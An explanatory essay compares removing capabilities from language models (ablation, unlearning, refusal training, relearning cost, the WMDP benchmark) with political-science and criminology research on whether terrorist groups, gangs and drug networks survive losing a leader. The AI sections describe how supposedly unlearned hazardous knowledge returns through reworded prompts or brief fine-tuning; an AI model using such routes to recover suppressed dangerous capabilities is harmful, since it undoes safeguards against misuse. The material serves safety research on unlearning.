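# Why removed capabilities return in neural networks, compared with how organizations survive the loss of a leader

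## What it means to remove a capability from a network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets from examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up many capabilities this way, including some their developers do not want. A model trained on enough virology might help someone make a pathogen, and a model can memorize private text. Researchers have tried to remove such capabilities from trained models, but often the capability is still there afterward or comes back with little effort.

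Removing a capability from a neural network can be compared with leader removal, the killing or capture of a group's leader. Researchers have studied when leader removal cripples terrorist groups, gangs and drug networks, and when someone else takes over the leader's work. For both groups and neural networks, the outcome plausibly depends on whether one part held the function or many parts shared it. However, a group can recruit and plan after its loss, unlike a neural network that nobody is training.

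### How a transformer produces its output

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own, transforms the information at a single position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes another vector of the same length and adds the result:

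vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It shows that the heads within a layer also act independently, so each head's output is added to the sum separately. Information that one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

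After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function turns the logits into probabilities. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion weights factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where "baseball" should get the highest logit. Since the output comes from a sum, one can work out how much each layer adds to the "baseball" logit. Deleting a layer often lowers that logit by less than the layer had added, because later layers change what they add. This effect is called self-repair.

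### Training, and what happens when it stops

Gradient descent sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a formula called the loss measures the error. The loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually follows. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in those directions, an update called a step, and goes on to the next batch of text.

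Pretraining is the long first training run over a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small and specific dataset. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, while their heaviest fine-tuning to teach those models biology used 300 million, well under a thousandth as much.

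Gradient descent changes a network's weights only during training. When a network is frozen, meaning in use but not in training, its weights stay fixed however long it runs, even if part of it has been deleted, so it does not heal the way tissue does.

Gradient descent changes a network's weights only to reduce the loss. If a small change near the output reduces the loss enough, training will then change the earlier layers little, and the mechanisms there that support the capability may survive mostly intact.

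### Four operations that go by the name of removal

**Ablation** replaces a component's output with zeros, an average, or the component's output on another input. All the weights elsewhere stay the same. Researchers mostly ablate to find out what a component contributes, and seldom to make a model safe.

**Unlearning** is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In one experiment, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used Korean text as the forget set and English text as the retain set. Most methods penalize the model both for doing well on the forget set and for doing badly on the retain set.

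Developers can also suppress a behavior by fine-tuning, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training targets what the model does, and the underlying knowledge may remain. Some of it probably has to remain, since a model must recognize a question about anthrax to refuse it. Lee and colleagues describe the usual training from human feedback as discouraging the use of a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability intact.

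The remaining option is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out before training begins. This removes nothing from a network, but the resulting never-taught model, trained from scratch without the unwanted material, is the standard for judging the other methods. It is also called the oracle in some papers. In the Korean experiment, the original model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the never-taught model trained on the English alone.

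Researchers do not distinguish these operations very well. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should refer only to deleting a precisely specified dataset, with a result nearly indistinguishable from retraining without it. Refusal training and the removal of general knowledge would need other names and other baselines. They worry that results from benchmarks that reward a model for not disclosing information get treated as evidence that the information is gone. Most work on language models uses the word more loosely, to mean removing a capability of which the forget set only gives examples, and this looser sense has probably become standard.

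### Three things loosely called regrowth

When a capability survives an ablation, the network is compensating for the missing component. The later layers' weights are unchanged, but these layers receive a different residual stream and therefore compute different outputs. The compensation disappears as soon as the ablated component is restored.

Relearning is the recovery of a removed capability through later fine-tuning, which changes the network's weights. The fine-tuning data may be the forget set itself or something only loosely related to it.

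A behavior that was only suppressed can return without any relearning, because the network still has the capability. Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough, with no change to the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites a case in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information by, among other methods, changing the format of the questions. A short run of fine-tuning can also bring a behavior back, but then it is hard to tell whether the training uncovered the capability or taught it again. For example, a model that answers virology questions after 50 training steps may have learned virology in those steps or may have already known it.

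### Suppression and erasure

Suppression stops a capability from showing in the output. Erasure leaves nothing in the weights that makes relearning cheaper than first learning.

Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition for single facts. Suppose one model is trained on text from our world, where the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and another on text from a world where it dates from 1949, and both then go through the same unlearning. If the method removes the fact, the final weights of the two models should not differ in any predictable way. Let Y be the fact's value (here, 1948 or 1949), θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition fits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge,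 so it does not carry over easily to a skill such as multiplication or reading Korean.

A network can stop outputting a feature but still hold the information needed to detect it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a very small network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, but keep reconstructing the others. Across 30 such networks, average detection of B fell from 0.853 to 0.504, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which looks like complete forgetting. They then reset a single number, the constant added to B's score before the network changes negative scores to zero. Detection rose to 0.820 because the signal for B was still present, below the cutoff.

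In that test, the part of the network that encodes the features had stayed fixed, so the signal could hardly have been lost. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train as well, at the same rate as the rest, resetting the constant recovered nothing (0.501), and a simple classifier reading the internal state also did little better than chance. More flexible classifiers still found traces of B. Suppression can therefore vary in depth, and a failed attempt at recovery does not show that the capability is gone.

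### Relearning cost and how to read it

Relearning cost is the number of fine-tuning steps or tokens needed to bring a removed capability back to a stated level. Taken alone it says little. Deeb and Roger object that without a reliable baseline nobody can tell whether a given number of steps means that the information was hidden or that it was gone. The never-taught model supplies the baseline:

ratio = (relearning cost of the treated model) / (cost for a never-taught model to reach the same level)

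Suppose a model that was never taught virology needs 1,000 training steps on virology text to score 60% on a virology test (these numbers are invented). Models A, B and C all learned virology, and each then went through a different removal method.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.05 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 |
| C | 3,000 | 3 |

Model A relearns virology twenty times faster than a model that never saw the material learns it. Its weights must have given it a head start, so the method suppressed virology without erasing it. Model B shows no head start, as we would expect if virology had been erased. Model C learns more slowly than the model that never saw the material. Erasure alone cannot explain this, because it cannot leave a model more ignorant than one that never saw the material. Something in model C must be slowing its learning, perhaps damaged weights or a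 method designed to make fine-tuning slow, and virology may or may not still be in the weights. Model B's result is also uncertain, though less so, because a head start and an obstacle to learning could cancel out. Relearning speed is conclusive by itself only when it is much faster than that of a model that never saw the material.

In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022), Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues call a ratio of this form the Anamnesis Index. They count the steps a model needs to come within a set margin, 5% in their experiments, of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. In one test, two methods each reduced a network's accuracy on a chosen handwritten digit to zero, but their ratios were 0.65 and 0.31. The method with the lower ratio had also wrecked the network's accuracy on the other nine digits, yet its network still relearned faster. The measure breaks down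 when the baseline, the never-taught network, learns too quickly. In some tests it reached the target within one pass through the data, and a few ratios came out above 200.

Real results fall on both sides of 1. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, compares how much of a forgotten category comes back after 50 steps of training on 20 examples. Every unlearned model recovered less than the never-taught model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities.

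The never-taught model is also the right comparison when the new training includes none of the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn particular images, reducing accuracy on those images to about 50%. Fine-tuning only on the retain set, the training images that were not unlearned, then raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never trained on the unlearned images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. Zero would have been the wrong target for unlearning because a never-taught model can classify many such images correctly after training on similar ones.

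### WMDP, the usual test

Measuring how much retraining it takes to restore a capability requires a test of whether the capability is back. For hazardous knowledge in language models, the usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

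The experts who wrote the benchmark used proxy questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or lies next to it, because publishing instructions for making weapons would itself be dangerous. To test these proxies, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy for biology, at least for that one unlearning method. A high score still does not mean a model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions about it.

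A low score can mean that the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Unlearning lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, found that these did only slightly better than chance, and took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But they acknowledge that the method does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public, and Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers can miss information in the weights. Some WMDP questions also draw on the same facts, so fine-tuning on one can teach the answer to another, and Deeb and Roger had to filter out the overlap before they could use the questions to test relearning.

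## Which groups survive the loss of a leader

A group that collapses after the police arrest its leader might have collapsed anyway. Researchers who study leader removal therefore need a baseline, just as those who study unlearning need a model that was never taught the capability. Political scientists have used different baselines and definitions of success, and have reached opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of cases.

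### Jordan's evidence that removal rarely works

Jenna Jordan's 2009 study covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which leaders of terrorist groups were killed or arrested. According to her 2011 summary for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, 53% of the groups that lost leaders this way fell apart, compared with 70% of the groups that never lost a leader this way.

Age was the strongest predictor of whether a group collapsed after losing a leader. Groups less than 10 years old were the most likely to collapse, and no group that had been active for more than 40 years did. Groups with fewer than 100 members were vulnerable, while removing a leader rarely worked against groups with more than 500. Religious groups that lost leaders collapsed less often than religious groups that did not, by 15 percentage points. The gap was 7 points for "ideological" groups, a category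 that includes Marxists, fascists and white supremacists. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Jordan also warned that surviving groups may become more lethal as younger and more radical leaders take over.

Even the ideological groups, which Jordan considers the easiest to destabilize, ended less often when they lost a leader than when they didn't. This odd result is probably due in part to longer-lived groups having more time to lose a leader. A group that lasts thirty years has probably lost several, but the police have little chance to catch the leader of a group that falls apart in its second year, so it usually counts as one that never lost a leader.

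A gap like Jordan's can appear even when removing a leader has no effect. Suppose that 100 groups form and 40 of them end before anyone finds their leaders. Governments then capture the leaders of 30 of the remaining 60. Half of those 30 groups later end, as do half of the 30 whose leaders were not captured. In total, 15 of the 30 groups that lost a leader have ended (50%), compared with 55 of the other 70 (79%), which include the 40 that ended early.

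*Leadership Decapitation* (Jordan, 2019) expanded the data to 1,276 removals between 1970 and 2016. *No Silver Bullets* (Tankel, 2021), which introduces a set of reviews of the book, puts the number of groups at 180, or about seven removals per group. The overall finding is milder than in 2009. Losing leaders had no statistically significant effect on whether a group survived, and it did not significantly reduce the group's activity. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were less likely to fall apart or slow down, and the most active groups became more active.

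### Bureaucracy, support and ideology

Jordan's theory is about why the result varies so much from group to group. It has three parts.

The first factor that helps a group survive is bureaucracy. A group with an administrative staff, a hierarchy and fixed rules has already decided who does what, and often who leads next. The leader holds an office that somebody else can fill. Groups tend to become more bureaucratic as they grow and age, so Jordan expects larger and older groups to be more likely to survive.

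Popular support gives a group the recruits, money and cover it needs to recover from its losses. Ideology affects how much the group needs its leader to explain its purpose. If its beliefs come from a religion or a national cause, the surrounding community will keep teaching them after the leader's death. A small revolutionary group more often depends on a doctrine that only the group, or even only the leader, can explain. In the 2011 version of the theory, ideology was not a separate factor and had its effect largely through communal support.

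Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, fits all three parts. It ran social services, schools and religious institutions, and combined a hierarchy at the top with fairly independent local networks. In 2004 Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmad Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi. The killings disrupted the group for a while but also provoked retaliation and outrage, and Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections two years later. Jordan concedes that killing key leaders may have made Hamas's attacks less deadly, although the number of attacks rose over time.

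Shining Path, a communist insurgency in Peru, declined even though its size and age suggested it would survive. Jordan chose it as a hard test for that reason. By her account, earlier removals had failed, and activity fell significantly only after the leader's arrest in 1999. She attributes this to a change in the group's popular support in the meantime.

The dating is open to dispute. Johnston (2012) argues in *Does Decapitation Work?* that the capture of the group's founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992 had already crippled its bid for power. His list of removed leaders includes Guzmán and Oscar Ramírez, whom the authorities caught in 1999. Support is also a problematic explanation unless someone measured it before the arrest, because otherwise the group's decline may be taken as evidence that it had lost support.

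### Price's reply: most groups depend on their leaders

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, starts from nearly the opposite picture. He argues that terrorist groups are violent, secret and held together by values rather than profit, and that each of these traits makes the leader harder to replace. (Drug cartels have only the first two, and Price thinks they replace leaders easily.)

Secrecy is the trait that bears most directly on Jordan's theory. Written rules and lists of roles would help a group run smoothly, but they would also help the police who found them. A deputy trained to take over may also become a rival to the leader. Guzmán prepared none of his lieutenants to command in his absence. Abu Nidal, who led the Palestinian organization named after him, had 170 of his followers murdered in a single night because he suspected them of treachery.

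Jordan (2012) reviewed both articles in *Article Review 15* and replied that many groups build a bureaucracy despite the risk. She also objected that a theory which treats all terrorist groups as dependent on their leaders cannot explain why some survive. This second objection seems right to me only as a criticism of the theory's scope, since the two authors describe the same mechanism.

Price and Jordan both think a group is fragile while its leader personally does work that nobody else is ready to do. In their view, it becomes robust once it is institutionalized, meaning that its roles, rules and ties to its surroundings outlast its individual members. Price thinks few terrorist groups get that far, while Jordan thinks many do.

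Losing its leader can also change a group from one kind to the other. Craig Whiteside, one of the reviewers Tankel introduces, describes the case of al-Qaeda in Iraq. After an American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, the group replaced the controversial foreigner with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat and set standard qualifications for the post, including religious training and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. The group later became the Islamic State. When its leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, it named a successor without revealing his identity, and none of its outlying provinces renounced their allegiance.

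### How long groups last after losing a leader

Price followed 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. A group normally had to have carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them deadly, to be included. Price counted a group's life from its first attack to its last, if two years without violence followed. The data include 204 killings or captures of a top leader and 95 departures for other reasons, such as resignation, expulsion or natural death.

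He used a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long patients survive or machines last:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·x)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the rate at which groups of age t end. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard for a group with none of the listed characteristics, x is the list of characteristics, and β is the list of their estimated effects. A characteristic with a hazard ratio of 2 doubles the hazard. Because the model accounts for when each loss happened, it does not count a group's years before a removal as years after it, which avoids the problem with comparing simple shares.

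Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. The figure depended on whether Price let the effect last for one year, two years or indefinitely. In a further model the effect shrank with time:

hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073t)

This gives a ratio of about 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concludes that removal may have no effect at around twenty years, although by this formula the ratio would not reach 1, meaning no effect, until about year thirty. He may mean that the estimate at twenty years is too uncertain to rule out no effect. He also treats t as the age of the group in his conclusions but defines it as years since the removal in the note to the formula. The first would mean that older groups withstand the loss of a leader better, and the second that the effect of the loss fades over time.

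Jordan mainly objects to attributing a group's end to the loss of a leader many years earlier. Only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, and if a group ends ten years afterward, something else may well have ended it. This is a good argument against letting the effect last indefinitely, but a weaker one against the one-year version of the model, in which groups that lost a leader also ended more often.

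A harder problem is that governments may catch leaders because a group is already failing. Price checked this by looking at leaders who died of illness or accident, since such deaths should have little to do with how well the group was doing. Groups that lost a leader this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that did not. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 11 to 16 such deaths, depending on how he counts them, no group ended in the year its leader died, and the result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

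### What Price's counts show about size and religion

Price reports that a group's size did not affect whether it survived the loss of its leader, and that religious groups were easier to destroy than nationalist ones after such a loss. Both findings contradict Jordan's. However, Price's own counts of which groups had ended by 2008 are closer to Jordan's view than his conclusions are.

| Groups in Price's data | Ended, of those whose leader was killed or captured | Ended, of the others |
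|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 members | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 members | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 members | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 members | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| All groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

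Among groups that lost their leader, nearly all of those with fewer than 100 members ended, compared with roughly 60% of larger ones. But Price's models showed no significant difference by size, perhaps because few of the smallest groups kept their leaders and could serve as a comparison.

Religious groups that lost a leader ended less often than nationalist groups that did. Price claims the opposite, based on a figure of "almost five times". From his description of the model, this appears to be an interaction term, the factor by which losing a leader changes the ratio of religious groups' risk of ending to nationalist groups' risk. If so, it has to be multiplied by the starting ratio. Religious groups were generally 77% less likely to end than nationalist groups, which gives a starting ratio of 0.23. Multiplying that by 5 gives about 1.15, so the two types would face about the same risk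 after losing a leader. Jordan and Price could then both be partly right, because losing a leader may greatly raise a religious group's risk, but from such a low level that the group still often survives.

The bottom row also shows the opposite pattern to Jordan's 53% and 70%, even before any modeling. One likely reason is that Price included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks. This left out groups that broke up after one or two, and few of those would have lasted long enough to lose a leader.

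### Comparing hits with misses

Johnston dealt with the selection problem differently, by comparing failed attempts on leaders with successful ones. Governments choose when to target a leader, but whether they succeed depends partly on luck. In 1916 a team working for the American general John Pershing poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill. Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he rode with another driver. If such accidents decide the outcome, failed attempts show what would have happened in the successful cases had the leader survived.

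Johnston found 118 attempts on top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. His basic equation was:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × SUCCESS + controls + error

Y is the outcome in the year of the attempt, and SUCCESS is 1 if the leader was killed or captured and 0 if he escaped. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference in Y between successful and failed attempts. Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and governments were 32 points more likely to win.

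The results for violence are weaker. Johnston found significantly fewer deaths and insurgent attacks after successes, but only when he adjusted for region and method of attack.

The design works only if hits and misses are otherwise alike. Johnston checked the type of government, national income, population, army size, terrain and distance from the capital, and only population differed noticeably. But none of these factors describes the insurgents. A group full of informers is easier to strike and probably closer to defeat. Johnston notes that members sometimes supply the intelligence used against their leaders. Informers could therefore make removing a leader look more effective than it is.

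Jordan objects that comparing successful and failed attacks leaves out groups whose leaders nobody attacked. Johnston partly answered this by comparing years with attempts to similar years without them. Successful attempts still made a campaign 28 percentage points more likely to end, while failed ones made no detectable difference. So the gap between successes and failures does not seem to come from failed attacks that angered the population and prolonged the war. Jordan also objects that looking only at top leaders favors finding an effect. This is a fair objection when judging a policy of targeting commanders at all levels, but the top leader is the right case for studying whether a group can replace its leader.

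### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret similar numbers. In Price's data, 31% of groups that lost a leader ended within two years. In Johnston's unadjusted figures, about 32% of campaigns ended in the year when the government removed a leader. Jordan considers a result like this a failure because most groups survive. Johnston compares the 32% with the roughly 9% chance that a campaign would end in an ordinary year, and sees a sizable advantage in removing leaders. Price calls collapse within two years a "silver bullet" standard and asks instead whether losing the leader shortened the group's life.

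Attack counts can also be badly wrong. Jordan's book, drawing on the Global Terrorism Database, lists 68 attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. The 2006 count is far too low, so the figures wrongly suggest that the group nearly stopped fighting in the year Zarqawi died and then recovered. Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the group issued in 2006 and 932 from 2007, over 90% of which claimed one or more attacks. Propaganda is an imperfect record too, but false claims could not explain so large a gap. Johnston took his figures on violence from the same database, so his results for attacks deserve similar caution.

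### Points of agreement and open disputes

None of the three authors expects most groups to end quickly after losing a leader. Jordan and Price agree that young groups are the most vulnerable and that removing a leader achieves little against groups more than about twenty years old. Al-Qaeda was past that age when bin Laden died. Jordan (2014), in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, expected no significant decline, and Price expected only a modest rise in the chance that the group would end. Al-Qaeda survived under bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and kept adding affiliates.

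Johnston's data seem to contradict them on age. Successful attempts raised the chance of government victory by 28 points in campaigns of up to ten years and by 46 points in longer ones. But only 27 observations come from the longer campaigns, and the difference between the two estimates is about as large as its margin of error. Jordan adds that a single cutoff at ten years could hide a decline after twenty.

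The effect of ideology is unsettled. Johnston found no clear difference between communist, separatist and Islamist insurgencies, though his data include only ten removals of Islamist leaders. He also found that killing leaders helped governments but capturing them had no significant effect, whereas Price could not distinguish the effects of the two.

Bureaucracy and popular support, the most important parts of Jordan's theory, have had the least direct testing. Neither Price nor Johnston measured popular support. Price's only measure of organizational structure was whether a group had one leader or several, and he called this measure weak. Jordan's statistical results, as she summarizes them, mostly concern a group's age, size and type, which are indirect measures of the bureaucracy and support that her case studies describe.

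## How criminal groups replace what they lose

A group's age and size help predict whether it will survive the loss of a leader, but not who will take over the leader's work, or how. Research on street gangs and drug networks offers more evidence on this, because researchers can interview gang members and police intelligence files often record who does which job.

### What makes a gang an institution

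The criminologist John Hagedorn calls some gangs "institutionalized". Hagedorn and Rauch (2007), in *Housing, Gangs, and Homicide*, give five criteria for such a gang:

- It persists when its leaders die, go to prison or outgrow gang life.
- Its organization is complex enough to offer several roles, including some for children.
- It can adapt to pressure, such as a police crackdown, without dissolving.
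- It meets some of its community's needs, for example for income, security or services.
- It gives its members a distinct outlook on the world.

Surviving a change of leader and adapting to a crackdown are outcomes. If surviving a leader's arrest is part of the definition of an institutionalized gang, then saying that a gang survived one because it was institutionalized is circular. But a researcher could check for roles, services and a shared outlook before any arrest and use them to predict these outcomes. These three criteria overlap with the bureaucracy, popular support and ideology in Jordan's theory of terrorist groups.

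Hagedorn and Rauch apply the idea to Chicago and New York. Chicago gangs that formed in the 1950s still existed half a century later, while New York gangs of the same age began dying out by the early 1970s and new ones took their place. So when crack cocaine arrived in the 1980s, the sellers in New York were mostly crews with weak ties to their neighborhoods, and the police took them off the streets. The crews could find new workers for a while, but Hagedorn and Rauch quote a study of Brooklyn drug markets in which the quality of the workforce fell steadily under police pressure, until employee theft and police seizures were causing losses every day.

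Similar pressure in Chicago put many gang leaders in prison, but the gangs broke into smaller pieces and carried on. The leaders had punished members who used violence without permission, and with the leaders gone, members of the same gang began to fight each other. One Gangster Disciple described the result as "everyman for himself". Chicago and New York had had similar homicide rates for decades, but by 2005 Chicago's was three times New York's.

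This is suggestive evidence at best. Hagedorn and Rauch interviewed only 14 gang members, whom they chose partly because their housing projects had been demolished or because displaced gangs had moved into their neighborhoods. They also acknowledge that crack reached Chicago later, so the fall in homicides may have come later too. New York had also spent more than $5 billion on housing, which could have reduced crime regardless of its gangs.

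A gang can also survive the loss of its leaders but change what it does. Frank's review of Hagedorn's 2008 book *A World of Gangs* recounts how this happened to the Conservative Vice Lords on Chicago's West Side. The gang began as protection against white youths, and by the late 1960s it was running businesses and festivals with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1969 Mayor Richard J. Daley declared war on gangs, and the authorities imprisoned the gang's leaders. The gang kept its name and members, but its community work ended and, cut off from jobs and the community, it turned to drug dealing. According to Hagedorn, it became institutionalized as a criminal organization only then.

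### Two gangs in one neighborhood

*Criminal Group Embeddedness and the Adverse Effects of Arresting a Gang's Leader* (Vargas, 2014) compares two gangs in Little Village, a largely Mexican neighborhood of Chicago, after each lost its president.

The Latin Kings held about four square miles there, divided into sections that each had a chief. Their local president, Augustin Zambrano, answered to a national leader in federal prison, who monitored the gang through his wife. Zambrano stayed so far in the background that none of the members Vargas interviewed knew his name. In September 2008 the FBI moved against him and 17 of the section chiefs. The gang's leaders in prison quickly appointed replacements for all 18. A violence-prevention worker who went to meet the new president found that he had just left prison and was still wearing an ankle monitor. The worker remembered the streets being quiet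 for about a week. Vargas found no significant change in violent crime in the territory over the next six months.

The 22 Boys had at least 150 members but only three blocks. They had no written rules, no middle managers and no leaders in prison. Their president, Rudy Cantu, ran the gang through a group of close friends, and most residents knew him. One neighbor recalled phoning him about a member who was carrying a gun carelessly in the street. Chicago police arrested Cantu in January 2010, and nobody took charge. Members stopped standing on their corners and stayed indoors, some of them for months.

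Two larger gangs from the surrounding blocks, the Latin Kings and the Satan Disciples, then tried to take the territory. Vargas concluded that the Latin Kings did not know about Cantu's arrest and were reacting to the empty corners. On February 3 a Latin King shot a Satan Disciple there, and three days later the victim's cousin fired at a group of Latin Kings and hit two women at a bus stop. In the year before Cantu's arrest, the two gangs had not fought each other in that territory.

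The 22 Boys got their blocks back about six weeks after the arrest. A member who lived in the suburbs came in and shot a Satan Disciple on February 23. Residents told Vargas that the rivals then stayed away and the 22 Boys returned to their corners, many of them visibly armed. So even a small gang built around one man could call on older members who had moved away. They restored the gang's ability to use force, but it is not clear that anyone replaced Cantu as the person who kept order on the block.

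Vargas uses the term "embeddedness" for a criminal group's relations with other criminal groups. He argues that arresting a gang's leader is most likely to increase violence when the gang has larger, better organized rivals nearby. On this view, a group has to replace its leader before a competitor notices the loss. The Latin Kings also had rivals nearby, but they had someone with the authority to name a successor, and their members never left the corners.

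The statistical evidence for the rise in violence is thin, since the spike consisted of those three shootings. Vargas estimated an increase of 1.38 violent crimes per 1,000 residents in the first month (standard error 0.77), compared with the city as a whole and after allowing for the weather and for trends in seven other gang territories. He marks the result as significant at the 5% level, but an estimate only 1.8 times its standard error normally falls just short of that. The interviews, court files and police reports are more convincing, because they show who shot whom and where. Still, Vargas began the study after residents told him that violence had risen, so he knew the outcome for the 22 Boys when he chose the case. The two gangs also differed in size, rules, leadership style and ties to prison, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences mattered.

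The case of the Gangster Disciples makes it doubtful that hierarchy alone is enough for a gang to survive the loss of its leaders. The gang was also large and hierarchical, but according to two earlier studies that Vargas cites, the arrest of its top leader, Larry Hoover, and 37 mid-level leaders crippled its structure.

### How Chicago's gangs lost their hierarchies

By 2018 many of Chicago's Black gangs no longer had a leader whose arrest would have mattered much. *The Fracturing of Gangs and Violence in Chicago* (Hagedorn, Aspholm and colleagues, 2019) describes small neighborhood cliques with little or no formal leadership, whose members often come from traditional gangs that used to be enemies. Individuals start most of the violence, usually over personal disputes, whereas gang leaders once ordered it.

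One cause they list is that the authorities isolated gang leaders in "supermax" prisons, where it was hard to communicate with members outside. This may help explain why the Latin Kings recovered and the Gangster Disciples did not, since imprisoned leaders can appoint a new president only if their orders reach those members. The drug trade had also become less profitable, and ordinary members were worn out after the gang wars of the 1990s.

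But Hagedorn and colleagues think the main cause was the demolition of public housing. They list eight developments, nearly all demolished between the mid-1990s and 2011, with a total of 10,474 apartments and about 55,500 displaced residents. Thousands of young people from different gangs moved into neighborhoods where other gangs were already established, and friendships in the new neighborhoods gradually came to matter more than old gang affiliations. Latino gangs, whose members had rarely lived in these developments, remained more intact, although some show signs of fracturing too.

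Demolition cannot fully explain the loss of central leadership. In Auburn Gresham, on the South Side, fewer displaced young people arrived, yet the local branches of the Black P. Stones still drifted away from any central leader and now share little beyond the name. The account comes mainly from a one-day conference of researchers and people who work with gangs, who did not formally vote on the conclusions.

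If the account is roughly right, these gangs kept their structure through decades of arrests, until they lost the housing where they recruited, their drug income and contact with leaders in prison in the same period. Violence continued after the hierarchies broke down. Chicago had 415 homicides in 2014, 784 in 2016 and 557 in 2018. However, much of the fracturing happened between 2004 and 2014, when homicide was relatively low, which does not fit well with the idea that breaking up a gang reliably makes a city more violent.

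### Refilling roles in a drug network

When a gang loses its president, somebody can appoint a new one. Many drug networks have no such position. They consist of people who grow, process, transport, finance and sell, and who find each other through people they know. If one of them goes to prison, the others have to find someone else with the same skill.

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, simulated this replacement process using Dutch police intelligence on cannabis growing. They removed people from the recorded network using several strategies, such as starting with those who had the most contacts or those who linked otherwise separate groups. They then filled the vacant roles by different rules, one of which favored candidates who were already socially close to the vacancy. The network often became more efficient afterward,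 meaning that shorter chains of contacts connected its members. This also made it less secure, because more direct contact gives the police more to detect.

A rule that favors nearby candidates is realistic. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a 2020 study of the Sicilian Mafia, notes that criminals often find replacements within a short social distance, because criminal ties tend to grow out of existing ones such as kinship. It also emphasizes redundancy, since a network with more relationships has more options when the police remove someone. But the study treats the Mafia's network as fixed, so it does not test how replacement works.

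van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, used a broader set of Dutch police intelligence, covering 2006 to 2023 and mostly concerning drugs. The people in it had between one and nine roles each. Some roles were common, such as trader, and others rare, such as electrician. People mostly had ties to others whose roles differed from their own, so few had two contacts who could do the same job. A drug producer who loses an electrician will therefore probably have to look beyond his own contacts, and a rare skill should be harder to replace than a common one.

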